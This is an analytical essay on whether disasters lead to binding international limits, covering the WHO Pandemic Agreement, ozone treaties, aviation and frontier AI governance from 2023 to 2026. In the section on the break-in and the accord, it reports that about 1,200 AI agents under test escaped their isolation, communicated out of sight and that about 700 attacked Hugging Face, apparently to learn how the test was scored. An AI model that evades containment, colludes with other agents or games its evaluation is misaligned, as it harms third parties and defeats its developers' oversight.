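WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in about 100 countries within a day and disrupted British hospitals. Wilkinson and colleagues credit it with helping to clarify which state behaviour in cyberspace is unacceptable. But governments had endorsed the relevant norms two years earlier, and they concede that the attack "produced minimal international governance". The attack's clearest effects were in Britain, which centralised its response to cyberattacks. Microsoft had released a fix for the vulnerability two months before the attack, and a researcher stopped the spread the same day by registering a web address. Governments may have seen little need for a treaty because better maintenance would have prevented most of the damage.

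### The unfinished Pandemic Agreement

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared COVID-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020. The disease has caused more than 7 million officially recorded deaths, and governments closed borders and confined people to their homes. If a severe shock and exceptional measures were enough to produce a binding limit, the pandemic should have produced one quickly.

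Governments adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. WHO describes it as legally binding, but it will not bind any state until 60 have ratified it. States cannot sign it until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens and the products made from them.

The annex is meant to set the terms of an exchange. Countries that detect a dangerous pathogen would quickly share samples and genetic sequences, and participating manufacturers would offer WHO 20 percent of the vaccines, tests and treatments they produce during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. Negotiators disagree about how to guarantee the manufacturers' contribution. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* that African governments want countries or regions to keep control of samples and data, and want companies to sign contracts before they get access. Speaking for the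 Africa Group, Algeria said that it would not trust "access by design and benefit by convenience".

The EU has proposed a different model. Buder (2026) explains in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* that both models include binding contracts with WHO but differ on who holds the data and when a company's duty to share begins. Each side fears doing its part first and getting nothing back, a problem similar to the one that defeated the Baruch Plan. Rich countries bought most of the early COVID-19 vaccines, so poorer countries have reason to insist on a guarantee. In this respect, the pandemic may have made agreement harder.

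Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline, and the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, gave them another year. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that the September round ended without consensus even on the definition of a pathogen with pandemic potential. After another round in November, governments said they still meant to finish in time for the May 2027 assembly (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). If they do, they will finish more than seven years after the COVID-19 emergency began.

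Even once completed, the WHO Pandemic Agreement would require fairly little of governments. It gives WHO no power to order lockdowns or vaccination, and it doesn't cap or ban any kind of laboratory research. Wilkinson and colleagues find its provisions on fair access and long-term funding missing or non-binding. Governments moved somewhat faster where binding rules already existed. In June 2024 they amended the International Health Regulations, which require them to report dangerous outbreaks. The amendments took effect in September 2025, though not for the United States, which had rejected them.

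Wilkinson and her colleagues blame the poor result on WHO's weakness, public distrust of experts and quarrels over where the virus came from. That seems plausible, but if such conditions decide whether a crisis leads to cooperation, they may explain the successful cases better than the crises do.

### Why duties to inform come first

In these cases, the new obligations on states were mostly to report, consult and submit to review. One likely reason is that a promise to report an accident costs almost nothing until an accident happens, whereas closing a reactor costs money immediately. Disasters also expose failures of communication clearly. The Soviet Union's two-day delay in reporting Chernobyl was obvious, but it took much longer to establish why the reactor exploded and what that implied for other designs.

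Disasters have sometimes led to real limits. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in March 1989, the United States passed a law to phase single-hulled tankers out of its waters. In 1992 governments amended the treaty on pollution from ships to require double hulls on new tankers and phase out older designs. This precedent supports Wilkinson and her colleagues better than most of those they cite, because it is a binding international restriction on a technology and came three years after the spill. Market access was also at stake, since shipowners could not ignore a rule that would close American ports to them.

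### The problem with studying only crises

A researcher who studies only the agreements that followed disasters may wrongly conclude that a disaster was needed each time. Suppose governments hold 10 negotiations over dangerous technologies soon after a disaster and 30 in quiet times, and half of each group ends in a binding limit. Disasters make no difference to the success rate, but the researcher sees only the five agreements that followed one and misses the fifteen reached in quiet times.

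This is selection bias, in which the way a study's cases are chosen distorts its result. Wilkinson and colleagues avoid the crudest form, studying only successes, by including COVID-19, which they count as a failure. But all three of their case studies begin with a crisis, so, like Sears's ten episodes, they cannot show whether international regimes have "rarely emerged from foresight alone", as the paper claims.

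The paper's recommendations include a possible exception to that claim. Its model for a treaty drafted in advance is the Kigali Amendment on refrigerants, which, according to the paper, was ready years before governments agreed to it. The paper names no crisis that led them to agree. Drafting treaties in advance therefore seems good advice whether or not a disaster follows. The first cuts to ozone-depleting chemicals are harder to classify, because the ozone hole was a shock even though most scientists had not yet accepted an explanation for it.

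Looking back too far also creates bias, because disasters are common enough that almost any treaty has one somewhere in its past. If serious accidents in some field happen at random, once every ten years on average, the chance that at least one occurred in the eight years before a given treaty is 1 − e^(−0.8), or about 55 percent, even if accidents have no influence on treaties. The chance that one occurred in the previous five months is only about 4 percent. The timing is therefore strong evidence that Chernobyl caused the 1986 conventions, especially as the United States had failed to get a treaty before the accident. The timing is much weaker evidence that Chernobyl caused the 1994 convention.

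### Disasters and warnings

A disaster can persuade people when a warning would not. The relaxed government in the worked example might dismiss its rival's warnings as a bargaining tactic, as European officials dismissed the American argument about sudden ozone collapse. An accident that hurt both countries could raise that government's estimate of the damage enough to make a treaty worth having, though not necessarily enough to stop it from cheating.

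Accidents can also reassure people. A government that expected a reactor failure to kill a million people might worry less after one that killed far fewer.

Wilkinson and colleagues think that language matters after a disaster. They want officials to present an AI crisis calmly as a shared international threat, because people might otherwise see it as an isolated failure or blame a rival. This advice concerns how to explain harm that everyone can see. It gives little support to emergency rhetoric before any harm has occurred, which lacks the visible harm that made Chernobyl persuasive. The urgent negotiations of 1986 also do not show that ordinary bargaining had to give way. Experts worked much faster than usual, but they still drafted the texts by consensus, recorded their reservations and sent the drafts through the agency's board.

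Waiting for a disaster also works only if the first one leaves governments able to respond. Governments could learn from Chernobyl because most of the damage was limited to one region. An engineered pathogen that spread worldwide might leave them unable to respond, so they would have to agree to limit the making of such pathogens before one spread.

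## Artificial intelligence since 2023: how the risk was framed and what was agreed

Warnings about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, came before the harm. In May 2023 hundreds of scientists and the heads of the leading AI companies put the danger in the same class as nuclear war. The first large incident of the kind they feared came three years later. Neither the warning nor the incident has yet led states to accept a treaty limit on frontier AI, though three and a half years is not long. Governments first agreed to cut ozone-depleting chemicals thirteen years after scientists first hypothesized the damage.

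| Date | Event or instrument | Who framed it, and how | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Extinction statement | Scientists and company heads, as a danger comparable to nuclear war | Nobody |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 governments and the EU, as possibly "catastrophic" harm | Nobody |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | 16 companies, as severe risks to keep below set thresholds | Companies, voluntarily |
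| June 2024 | EU AI Act | EU lawmakers, as risks to health, safety and rights | Companies and public bodies active in the EU, by law |
| September 2024 | Council of Europe convention | Governments, as a danger to rights and democracy | States that ratify it, once it takes effect |
| November 2024 | US-China statement on nuclear weapons | Two presidents, as a matter of human control | Nobody |
| August 2025 | UN scientific panel and dialogue | UN members, as a need for shared evidence | Nobody |
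| July 2026 | Break-in at Hugging Face | OpenAI, as a "warning shot" | – |
| July to November 2026 | Calls for slower progress | Company staff and chief executives, as development outrunning control | Nobody |
| September 2026 | White House accord | The president and AI companies, under the name "Super Intelligence" | Companies, voluntarily |

The two legally binding texts are about rights and safety, while the most alarming statements led only to voluntary measures. But both texts come from European institutions that routinely make law, and neither caps what a company may build.

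### Warnings, summits and the UN

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the extinction statement on 30 May 2023. Its single sentence begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and proposes no particular rule. The signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. DuPont had called the ozone hypothesis speculative, whereas these executives gave the warning about their own industry's technology. Deogin thinks AI companies will therefore find it harder than oil companies did to play down the danger later.

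That November, Britain hosted a summit at Bletchley Park. The United States and China both signed its declaration, which acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories promised to keep meeting and to support research, but accepted no obligations. At the next summit, in Seoul, sixteen companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. By the Paris summit of February 2025, governments had largely dropped the language of catastrophe. US Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. About sixty countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused.

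In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a forty-member scientific panel and an annual dialogue among governments, both limited to non-military AI. The panel summarises evidence but does not recommend policies. The United States was one of two countries that voted against when the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026. The ozone treaty's expert panels, by contrast, advise governments that have already agreed to cuts.

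The United States and China have agreed on very little about AI. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political promise not to do something neither government was known to be planning. In July 2025 the Trump administration called its AI strategy "Winning the Race", and days later China's premier proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. In June 2026, the Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026) was still calling for a "technological disarmament pact" between the two countries.

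### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, began studying a possible AI treaty in 2019, well before the extinction statement. The treaty that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature on 5 September 2024 uses the language of ordinary regulation. In the preamble, governments express concern about discrimination, surveillance, censorship and threats to human dignity, but do not mention extinction or human survival. The Council of Europe (2026) calls the treaty the first legally binding international treaty on AI, and by June 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan.

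The Council of Europe's convention on AI is not yet binding. It will take effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed only one ratification by late October 2026, from the EU, which is not a member. At least four more signatories, including three member states, must still ratify it.

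Once in force, the convention would require fairly little. Most of its articles oblige a government to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a government whose laws already suffice need not change them. Governments must assess risks to rights, offer people a way to complain, and report to the other parties within two years. They must also consider whether to ban uses of AI that they judge incompatible with human rights or democracy, but they do not have to ban any.

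The rules apply directly to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each government declares how it will "address risks". Norway has said it will apply the convention's principles to them, Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures", and the EU will rely on its own AI Act. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) warns that this lack of clarity could undermine the treaty, because private companies do much of the work on AI. Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, quoted in SecurityWeek, called the principles "so overbroad and fraught with caveats" that they raised serious questions about enforcement.

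For frontier AI, the exemptions matter more than the vagueness:

- Matters of national defence are outside the treaty entirely.
- A government need not apply it to activities that protect national security.
- Research and development on systems "not yet made available for use" is exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

A company could therefore train a model far more dangerous than any that exists today without the treaty applying, as long as it tested the model safely and did not release it. The 1944 Chicago Convention also excluded military aircraft from its common rules, but it did not exempt the building of airliners.

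The convention would also be hard to strengthen. An amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it, whereas two-thirds of the ozone treaty's parties can speed up cuts for all of them. China took no part in the drafting, so it cannot join until the convention is in force and every party agrees to invite it.

The convention shows that governments will negotiate and sign a treaty on AI without treating AI as an emergency. But it does not cap, cut or forbid anything, so it is not a counterexample to the claim that binding limits require emergency framing.

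### What EU law adds

The EU's AI Act has more force. It sorts uses of AI by risk, sets strict standards for the riskier ones, and bans some outright, such as social scoring (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, *Moving beyond competition*). The ban on social scoring applies to governments as well as companies, so 27 states have accepted a binding prohibition on one use of AI.

The Act also covers the models themselves. Developers of the most capable ones must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover and, if necessary, order it to withdraw a model from the European market. This is the nearest thing to a binding limit on frontier AI, and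 it relies on control of market access, much as aviation regulators do. But a developer can still train any model outside the EU, and the Act exempts military and national security uses. The EU also has few frontier developers, so its governments gave up less by regulating than the United States or China would.

It is unclear whether alarm about AI influenced the EU's AI Act. The Commission proposed it in April 2021 as product regulation. Lawmakers later added the rules on general-purpose models, and were still negotiating them in September 2023 when the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, quoted the extinction statement to the European Parliament. She may have helped those rules survive, or lawmakers may simply have been responding to the spread of chatbots. Either way, the EU passed the rules through its normal legislative procedure.

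### The break-in and the accord

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. The harm was small compared with earlier disasters, so the incident is a weak test of the Chatham House argument that binding rules will follow a crisis. But it fits the 2023 warnings better than any earlier event, because the developer had lost control of its own systems.

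Some responses were ordinary, such as the lawsuit California filed against OpenAI in November, alleging inadequate safeguards. Others came from inside the industry. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported the call.

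OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a more specific proposal, which the engineer Fauchet (2026) describes in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*. Developers would agree on common capability limits and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone. These limits would be demanding, but the proposal has the form of risk management, since developers could go further once they reached a measurable safety margin.

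On 29 September President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a term the administration uses for all AI. The accord's commitments are voluntary. On 3 December the White House said that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

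The accord followed the break-in by about two months, and the timing suggests that the shock helped. The companies' own appeals in September may have mattered just as much. As after Chernobyl, the parties agreed mostly to oversight, but this time no government took on an obligation to another, and the companies' promises are not legally binding. Outside auditors could make a difference if, as in aviation, someone can shut out a company that fails an audit.

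### Threat and risk in American texts

Whether officials describe AI as an enemy's weapon or as a hazard to manage may affect what they are willing to agree to. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells examined 25 American texts from government bodies, from technical organisations and experts, and from CNN and the *New York Times*. They derived codes such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation" from securitization theory and added more after a first reading, for a total of thirty. They then counted how often each code appeared and which ones appeared together.

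Government texts differed sharply in their emphasis on militarization and regulation. In the interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, "militarization" made up 10.7 percent of all codings and "regulation" 3.3 percent. The report referred to China 696 times. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, "militarization" made up 1.6 percent and "regulation" 20.3 percent. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells attribute the difference mainly to the different jobs of the bodies that issued the texts. They also note that most of the threat-based texts date from Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's, but they consider this inconclusive.

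Their counts for the whole set of texts point to another contrast, which they don't stress:

| Code | Times it appeared with "regulation" | Times it appeared with "militarization" |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | 66 | 27 |
| Threat | 7 | 11 |
| Catastrophic | 19 | 0 |
| Adversary | 1 | 18 |

"Risk" was about three times as common as "threat" overall. After adjusting for that, "risk" was still about three times as likely to appear with "regulation", but the two were about equally likely to appear with "militarization". The difference is much larger in the bottom two rows, where texts that called AI catastrophic tended to discuss regulation and texts that named an adversary tended to discuss military power. Who or what the danger is seems to matter more than whether people call it a risk or a threat. The numbers are small, though, and the words come from people who already had different concerns. Scientists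 who fear a catastrophe already want regulation, and a defence commission already thinks about rivals.

Some of the classifications are also debatable. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class the extinction statement as threat-based because it mentions extinction and compares AI to nuclear war. Yet it uses the word "risk", and its signatories asked only that the problem be a priority. They class statements by the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of scientists, as risk-based, although these also refer to "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity".

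They conclude that governments should manage AI through ordinary regulation and precaution, which they expect to last longer and be better for cooperation than emergency measures. They think risk language also has drawbacks, because it can spread a permanent, diffuse sense of insecurity.

The study is weak evidence about treaties. All its texts are American, and it measures what people wrote, not what governments later agreed to, so it cannot show that risk language leads to more cooperation. Its main example of ordinary regulation is Biden's order, which required developers of the largest models to report on training and tests. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells compare this to normal practice in medicine and aviation, but the order based the requirement on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law for directing industry in the interest of national defence. Trump revoked the order on his first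 day back in office, which also raises doubts about how durable such regulation is.

### The dispute over Aschenbrenner

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who founded an investment firm, published the essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He argued that AI far beyond human ability was close, that it would decide the balance of power, and that the United States needed a government-led project to build it before China did.

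Deogin replied that such writing helps to create the race it claims to describe. By Deogin's count, the essay uses "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. Of its seven uses of "existential", three refer to a race with China and only one clearly refers to the danger AI poses to humanity. Deogin argues that once officials believe survival depends on winning, they will race even without a serious competitor, as the United States did when it continued the Manhattan Project after Germany's bomb programme had failed. Aschenbrenner expects the United States to use its lead to slow down and make the technology safe, but Deogin doubts that a security establishment would slow down after being told for years that it must win.

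Deogin therefore prefers humanity securitization, in which the technology itself is the enemy. This draws on Sears's theory and so has the same problems, but Deogin also makes two arguments from the interests of states. First, nobody has superintelligence yet, so neither side would face the problem that helped defeat the Baruch Plan, of giving up a weapon it already held while the other built one. Second, if such a system could defeat nuclear deterrence, a rival might attack before it was finished. Because the race would then probably end in war, both sides could gain by agreeing not to race, provided that each could monitor the other closely enough.

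Stephen Clare, commenting on the post, objected that Deogin treated the matter as a choice between narratives and neglected incentives. He quoted a passage in which Aschenbrenner calls a safety treaty "fanciful". Aschenbrenner argues that two governments that took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it would also see what they could gain by developing it first, and that each would expect the other to cheat. Deogin admitted missing the passage but still thought the argument needed more support.

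Clare's objection is a good one, because changing the language doesn't remove the advantage of cheating. But incentives depend partly on what officials believe they would win, and Aschenbrenner tried in his essay to persuade them that the prize was enormous. As in the worked example in the opening section, a bigger prize can make a treaty worthless to two governments that both wanted it. It is still disputed whether either side could detect cheating in time, and the choice of narrative cannot settle that.

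Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells take a position between the two. They think national security measures can protect everyone when the danger is shared. If a government made developers block help with biological weapons purely to protect its own citizens, other countries would be safer too. Even a measure aimed at a rival can help. If American companies guarded their models more closely to stop China from copying them, the models would also be harder for terrorists to steal. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells thank Gideon Futerman, who wrote the Deogin post, for his comments on their article, so the two sets of arguments are not entirely independent.

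Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think that registering and controlling every model above some level of capability would probably require securitization. Deogin suggests that even a moratorium might not, because if only a vast state project could build superintelligence, governments that never came to see it as vital to national survival would decline to pay for one. That argument is weaker now that private companies have paid for frontier AI themselves and earn large revenues from it. A moratorium would now take something valuable away from those companies and from the countries where they are based.

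### Appeals for binding rules in 2026

Several prominent people have since called for binding international rules by stressing how grave the danger is. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the international chemical weapons watchdog, did so in September. Their *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) argues that governments have dealt with global dangers before, from nuclear weapons to infectious disease, and must now do the same for AI. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, by the lawyers Koh and Walton (2026), treats company leaders' warnings as a reason for urgent legal work.

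The precedents are less encouraging than Robinson and Üzümcü suggest. The first attempt at nuclear control failed, and the treaties that followed left the largest arsenals in place. The pandemic agreement still binds nobody. Their examples do show that states can agree on binding law amid fear, so talk of existential risk does not always prevent agreement.

Other advocates of binding rules rely on more ordinary concerns. The Irish Times argued that a pact would make everyone feel more secure, appealing to each country's own interest. Fauchet wants a global agreement mainly because of jobs, and cites a June 2026 survey in which 71 percent of American adults expected AI to reduce employment over the next twenty years. He argues against relying on companies because they face a prisoner's dilemma. A company that adopts a stricter standard falls behind, so "Voluntary limits reward whoever ignores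 them". He applies the same reasoning to countries. These arguments don't depend on believing that AI could cause human extinction. His historical evidence is weaker. He points out that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but fear of retaliation probably explains that better than any treaty does.

Experiments offer only limited help in choosing between these appeals. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments that showed news headlines to 10,800 people. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, without making them less worried about harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence against the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present problems. But the experiments measured worry, not support for a treaty,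 and someone who became more afraid of AI could conclude that their own country should build it first.

### The Cambridge proposal

Turobov, Coyle and Harding, of the University of Cambridge, think that seeking one grand agreement is a mistake. They studied 714 documents on AI from the UN, NATO, the World Trade Organization and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, using ChatGPT to help identify themes and reviewing the results by hand. They recommend cooperation in five fields where countries share problems: the environment, health, education, agriculture and cybersecurity.

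*Beyond the AI arms race* (Turobov, 2026) extends the work to 1,041 documents from nine bodies, including the African Union and ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. Turobov found the bodies setting similar goals by different means, which he calls "functional equivalence", rather than splitting into rival camps as he had expected. On transparency, for example, ASEAN wants people to know when AI affects a decision about them. Members of APEC, a forum of Pacific economies, rely on officials who approve systems before use. The African Union wants explanations that make sense in local terms. Turobov thinks all three approaches let people question and correct a decision, so governments could accept each other's rules without making them identical. He expects this convergence to outlast changes of government because nobody had to negotiate it.

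The proposal does not depend on an emergency, and it includes countries that a deal between the United States and China would leave out. It also seems realistic for hospitals or crop forecasts, where each country gains from using AI well whatever the others do. But the evidence consists of policy documents, most of which are not binding. Similar wording about transparency does not show that patients in Jakarta and Nairobi have the same chance of overturning a bad decision. Turobov's own example of fast cooperation on shared problems is the use of AI during COVID-19, which was itself an emergency.

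Governments already practise something like functional equivalence when they accept each other's aviation licences, but that arrangement relies on a common minimum standard, audits and the threat of losing routes. Turobov does not propose a minimum standard for frontier models or a penalty for falling below it. A government that wanted to race could therefore support cooperation in all five of the group's fields without slowing down.

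## What separates the cases, and where AI falls

The cases differ in how much they required of states, how people had described the danger, and whether something had already gone wrong.

| Case | Binding limit on states | Depth | Framing before agreement | Disaster before agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago Convention, 1944 | Standards with an opt-out, no cap | Higher for states with weak regulators | Risk framing for safety | World war; crashes prompted later rules |
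| Atomic energy plan, 1946 | None agreed | Would have been very high | Survival of humanity | Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | Yes | Low to moderate | Fear of nuclear war | Near miss over Cuba |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Yes | Low for superpowers, high for states able to build a bomb | Security framing | None shortly before |
| Hijacking convention, 1970 | Duty to prosecute, no cap | Low | Alarm | Wave of hijackings |
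| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Yes | Low for the United States, high for the Soviet Union, which cheated | Security framing, plus a calm staff review | None |
| Ban on shooting down airliners, 1984 | Yes | Low | Outrage | Korean airliner, 1983 |
| Chernobyl conventions, 1986 | Duty to report, no cap | Low | Urgency | Chernobyl |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Yes | Low for the United States, moderate for Europe | Mostly risk framing | Ozone hole, cause unproven |
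| Ozone phase-out, 1990 | Yes | Moderate | Alarming science, ordinary bargaining | Proven ozone loss |
| Basel III, 2010 | None | High for banks | Crisis | Financial crash |
| Double hulls for tankers, 1992 | Yes | Moderate | Mainly pollution control | Exxon Valdez |
| Nuclear safety convention, 1994 | Duty to review, no cap | Low | Risk framing | Chernobyl, eight years before |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Yes, for industrial countries | Low for many | Repeated warnings | None in particular |
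| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Duty to set targets, not to meet them | Low | Frequent emergency language | None in particular |
| Kigali Amendment, 2016 | Yes | Moderate | Some emergency language | None |
| Internet protocols | None | – | Routine | None |
| State hacking | None, only voluntary norms | – | National security | WannaCry, after the first norms |
| Pandemic Agreement, 2025 | Not in force, no cap | Low | Declared emergency | COVID-19 |
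| Council of Europe AI convention, 2024 | Not in force, no cap | Low | Risk framing | None |
| Frontier AI, 2023 to 2026 | None | – | Warnings of extinction, rivalry with China | Hugging Face break-in, little harm |

Alarm is so common in the table that it does little to separate success from failure. Some kind of alarm or shock came before nearly all of the nine cases that ended in a binding limit, as a defender of emergency framing would expect. But alarm was also strong before the atomic energy plan and the Pandemic Agreement, and neither produced a limit.

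The entries for depth and framing are judgements, and the framing entry for ozone matters a great deal. IISD's policy brief *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* says that "the world was struck with fear" when scientists found the ozone hole. If the negotiators were afraid too, sceptics of emergency framing lose their best case. But the negotiators' conduct suggests they were calmer, since European governments dismissed the American talk of sudden collapse and signed anyway.

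It seems to matter more whether states had another way to get what they were giving up. The superpowers could test bombs underground, and the United States could deter a germ attack with nuclear weapons. Chemical companies had substitutes for the ozone-depleting gases or were close to having them. Shipyards knew how to build double hulls, and air forces could force an airliner to land. This pattern fits seven of the nine cases. Kyoto is the clearest exception, because nothing cheap could replace coal and oil in 1997, and its caps held mainly where they were lenient. The pattern deserves some suspicion, because it is easy to identify a substitute once one knows that a treaty succeeded.

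### Ozone, aviation, the internet and AI compared

| Feature | Ozone | Aviation | Internet | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from acting alone | Very large for the United States | Safer passengers at home | Large for shared protocols, small for some security measures | Real, but may last only months |
| Substitutes | Arriving by 1987 | Not needed | Not needed | Older models for most users, none for a state seeking a lead |
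| Producers | About 15 | A few makers of airliners, many airlines | Tens of thousands of networks | Few owners of chips, many holders of copied models |
| Agreed measure | Tonnes, weighted by ozone damage | Audit scores and accidents | Whether machines connect | None; computing power is a rough proxy |
| Monitoring | Trade data and air samples | Audits; crashes are public | Instant for lost connections, poor for hacking | Large data centres are visible, their work is not |
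| Military use | Minor | Excluded from the common rules | Shared protocols, unrestrained hacking | Often the same models |
| Leverage | Trade ban on outsiders | Loss of routes | Browsers' lists of trusted issuers | Chips and rich markets |
| Speed of change | Years | Years | Months to years | Months |

The United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country had followed. Nobody has a credible estimate of what it would gain from acting alone on frontier AI, but it would surely gain something. Stricter American rules could prevent many accidents, because American companies own most of the world's AI chips and one of them was running the agents that broke into Hugging Face. The United States was in a similar position on ozone, when it accounted for about a third of world CFC production and consumption, according to the Stimson Center.

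As with ozone, however, acting alone would mostly delay the problem. If American companies alone stopped building more capable models, the benefit would last until someone else caught up.

Whether more advanced AI has a substitute depends on who is giving it up. Most customers could manage with today's models if better ones never came. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in September the best downloadable model was three points behind the leading closed one on a common index, at 60 percent of the price. A government that wants a lead over its rivals has no such substitute, because it wants to avoid everyone having an equally good model. Giving up more advanced AI would therefore be like giving up ozone-depleting chemicals for a hospital or a bank, but like giving up nuclear weapons for a defence ministry.

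### Few owners of chips, many copies of models

By one count in the Stimson Center's study, only 15 companies made ozone-depleting chemicals when the ozone hole first caused concern. Even fewer companies own most of the world's AI computing power. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Google alone holds about a quarter. It puts the combined share of Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at 71 percent at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad, though smuggling probably involves too few chips to change the picture much.

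Training a new frontier model takes many chips, so enforcing a treaty on training would mean monitoring few companies. Finished models spread much more easily. Developers of open-weight models publish the numbers that make up the model, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run it.

Several groups have measured how far these models trail the closed ones:

- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a closed model had first matched each open one's score. On 3 December 2026 the answer was 93 days earlier for the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 177 days earlier for the best American one, Amazon's Ergo.
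- On its own index, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026.
- In cybersecurity, the British government's AI Security Institute put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten, in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The best open model it tested was the Chinese GLM-5.2.
- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reached a similar figure for its successor, GLM-5.3.

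These comparisons use publicly available closed models, so the companies' private models may be further ahead. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, also judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" in cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models. But by AISI's figures, a dangerous hacking ability that appeared in a closed model in January could become free to download between May and August. The lag might grow if the leading companies stopped, because others learn from their methods and outputs, though nobody can test that in advance.

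The ozone precedent fits open-weight models badly. A refrigerator maker needs new CFCs for every refrigerator, so closing the CFC factories eventually ends the supply. Copying a model costs almost nothing, and no treaty can recall the copies. Governments have so far left open models alone. Mozilla reports that Washington debated banning them in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary review of frontier models for cyber risk leaves out open ones. Open models also help defenders, as when Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to protect itself during the July break-in.

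### What to count, and who could check

*From Particles to Policy* (2026), a paper about solar geoengineering, credits much of the ozone treaty's success to what it measured. Governments counted the chemicals their countries produced and consumed, so they did not have to argue about the thickness of the ozone layer. The nearest equivalent for AI is compute, the number of calculations used to train a model.

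A company can count its calculations about as easily as a factory can count the tonnes it produces. But a tonne of CFC-11 does the same damage whenever someone makes it, whereas a given amount of compute produces a more capable model each year as methods improve. If, for example, better methods halved the compute needed for any given ability every year, then after three years a fixed cap would allow a model that originally needed eight times as much compute. Governments would have to cut the cap to an eighth to keep the same limit on ability.

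Capability thresholds target the danger directly. For example, a developer might have to stop when a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. So far, companies have set their own thresholds, and governments have not agreed on common ones. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers it an open problem to tell when safety work has advanced enough for development to continue.

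Counting accidents, as aviation does, would not settle it either. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) reports that recorded AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. The total mixes privacy complaints with security failures, and it would have risen anyway as more people used AI and more journalists covered it.

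Wasil and colleagues conclude from their case studies that any AI agreement will probably need effective verification as its foundation. A frontier data centre is easier to find than a germ weapons laboratory because the building and its electricity supply are huge. Working out what the chips inside are doing is harder, since they can train a forbidden model one week and serve customers the next. Some researchers have proposed chips that would stop working unless every party to a treaty supplied a digital key. Finke assumes that no such system will be ready and that states will comply mainly to protect their reputations.

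Good technology would not be enough for verification, because inspections also depend on political relations. Under the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, which took effect in 1994, American and Russian inspectors could watch some of each other's missile facilities around the clock. Its successor relied on periodic visits, and Russia ended even those in 2022, when relations had collapsed over Ukraine, although the missiles were no harder to count than before.

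### Military demand and the American lead

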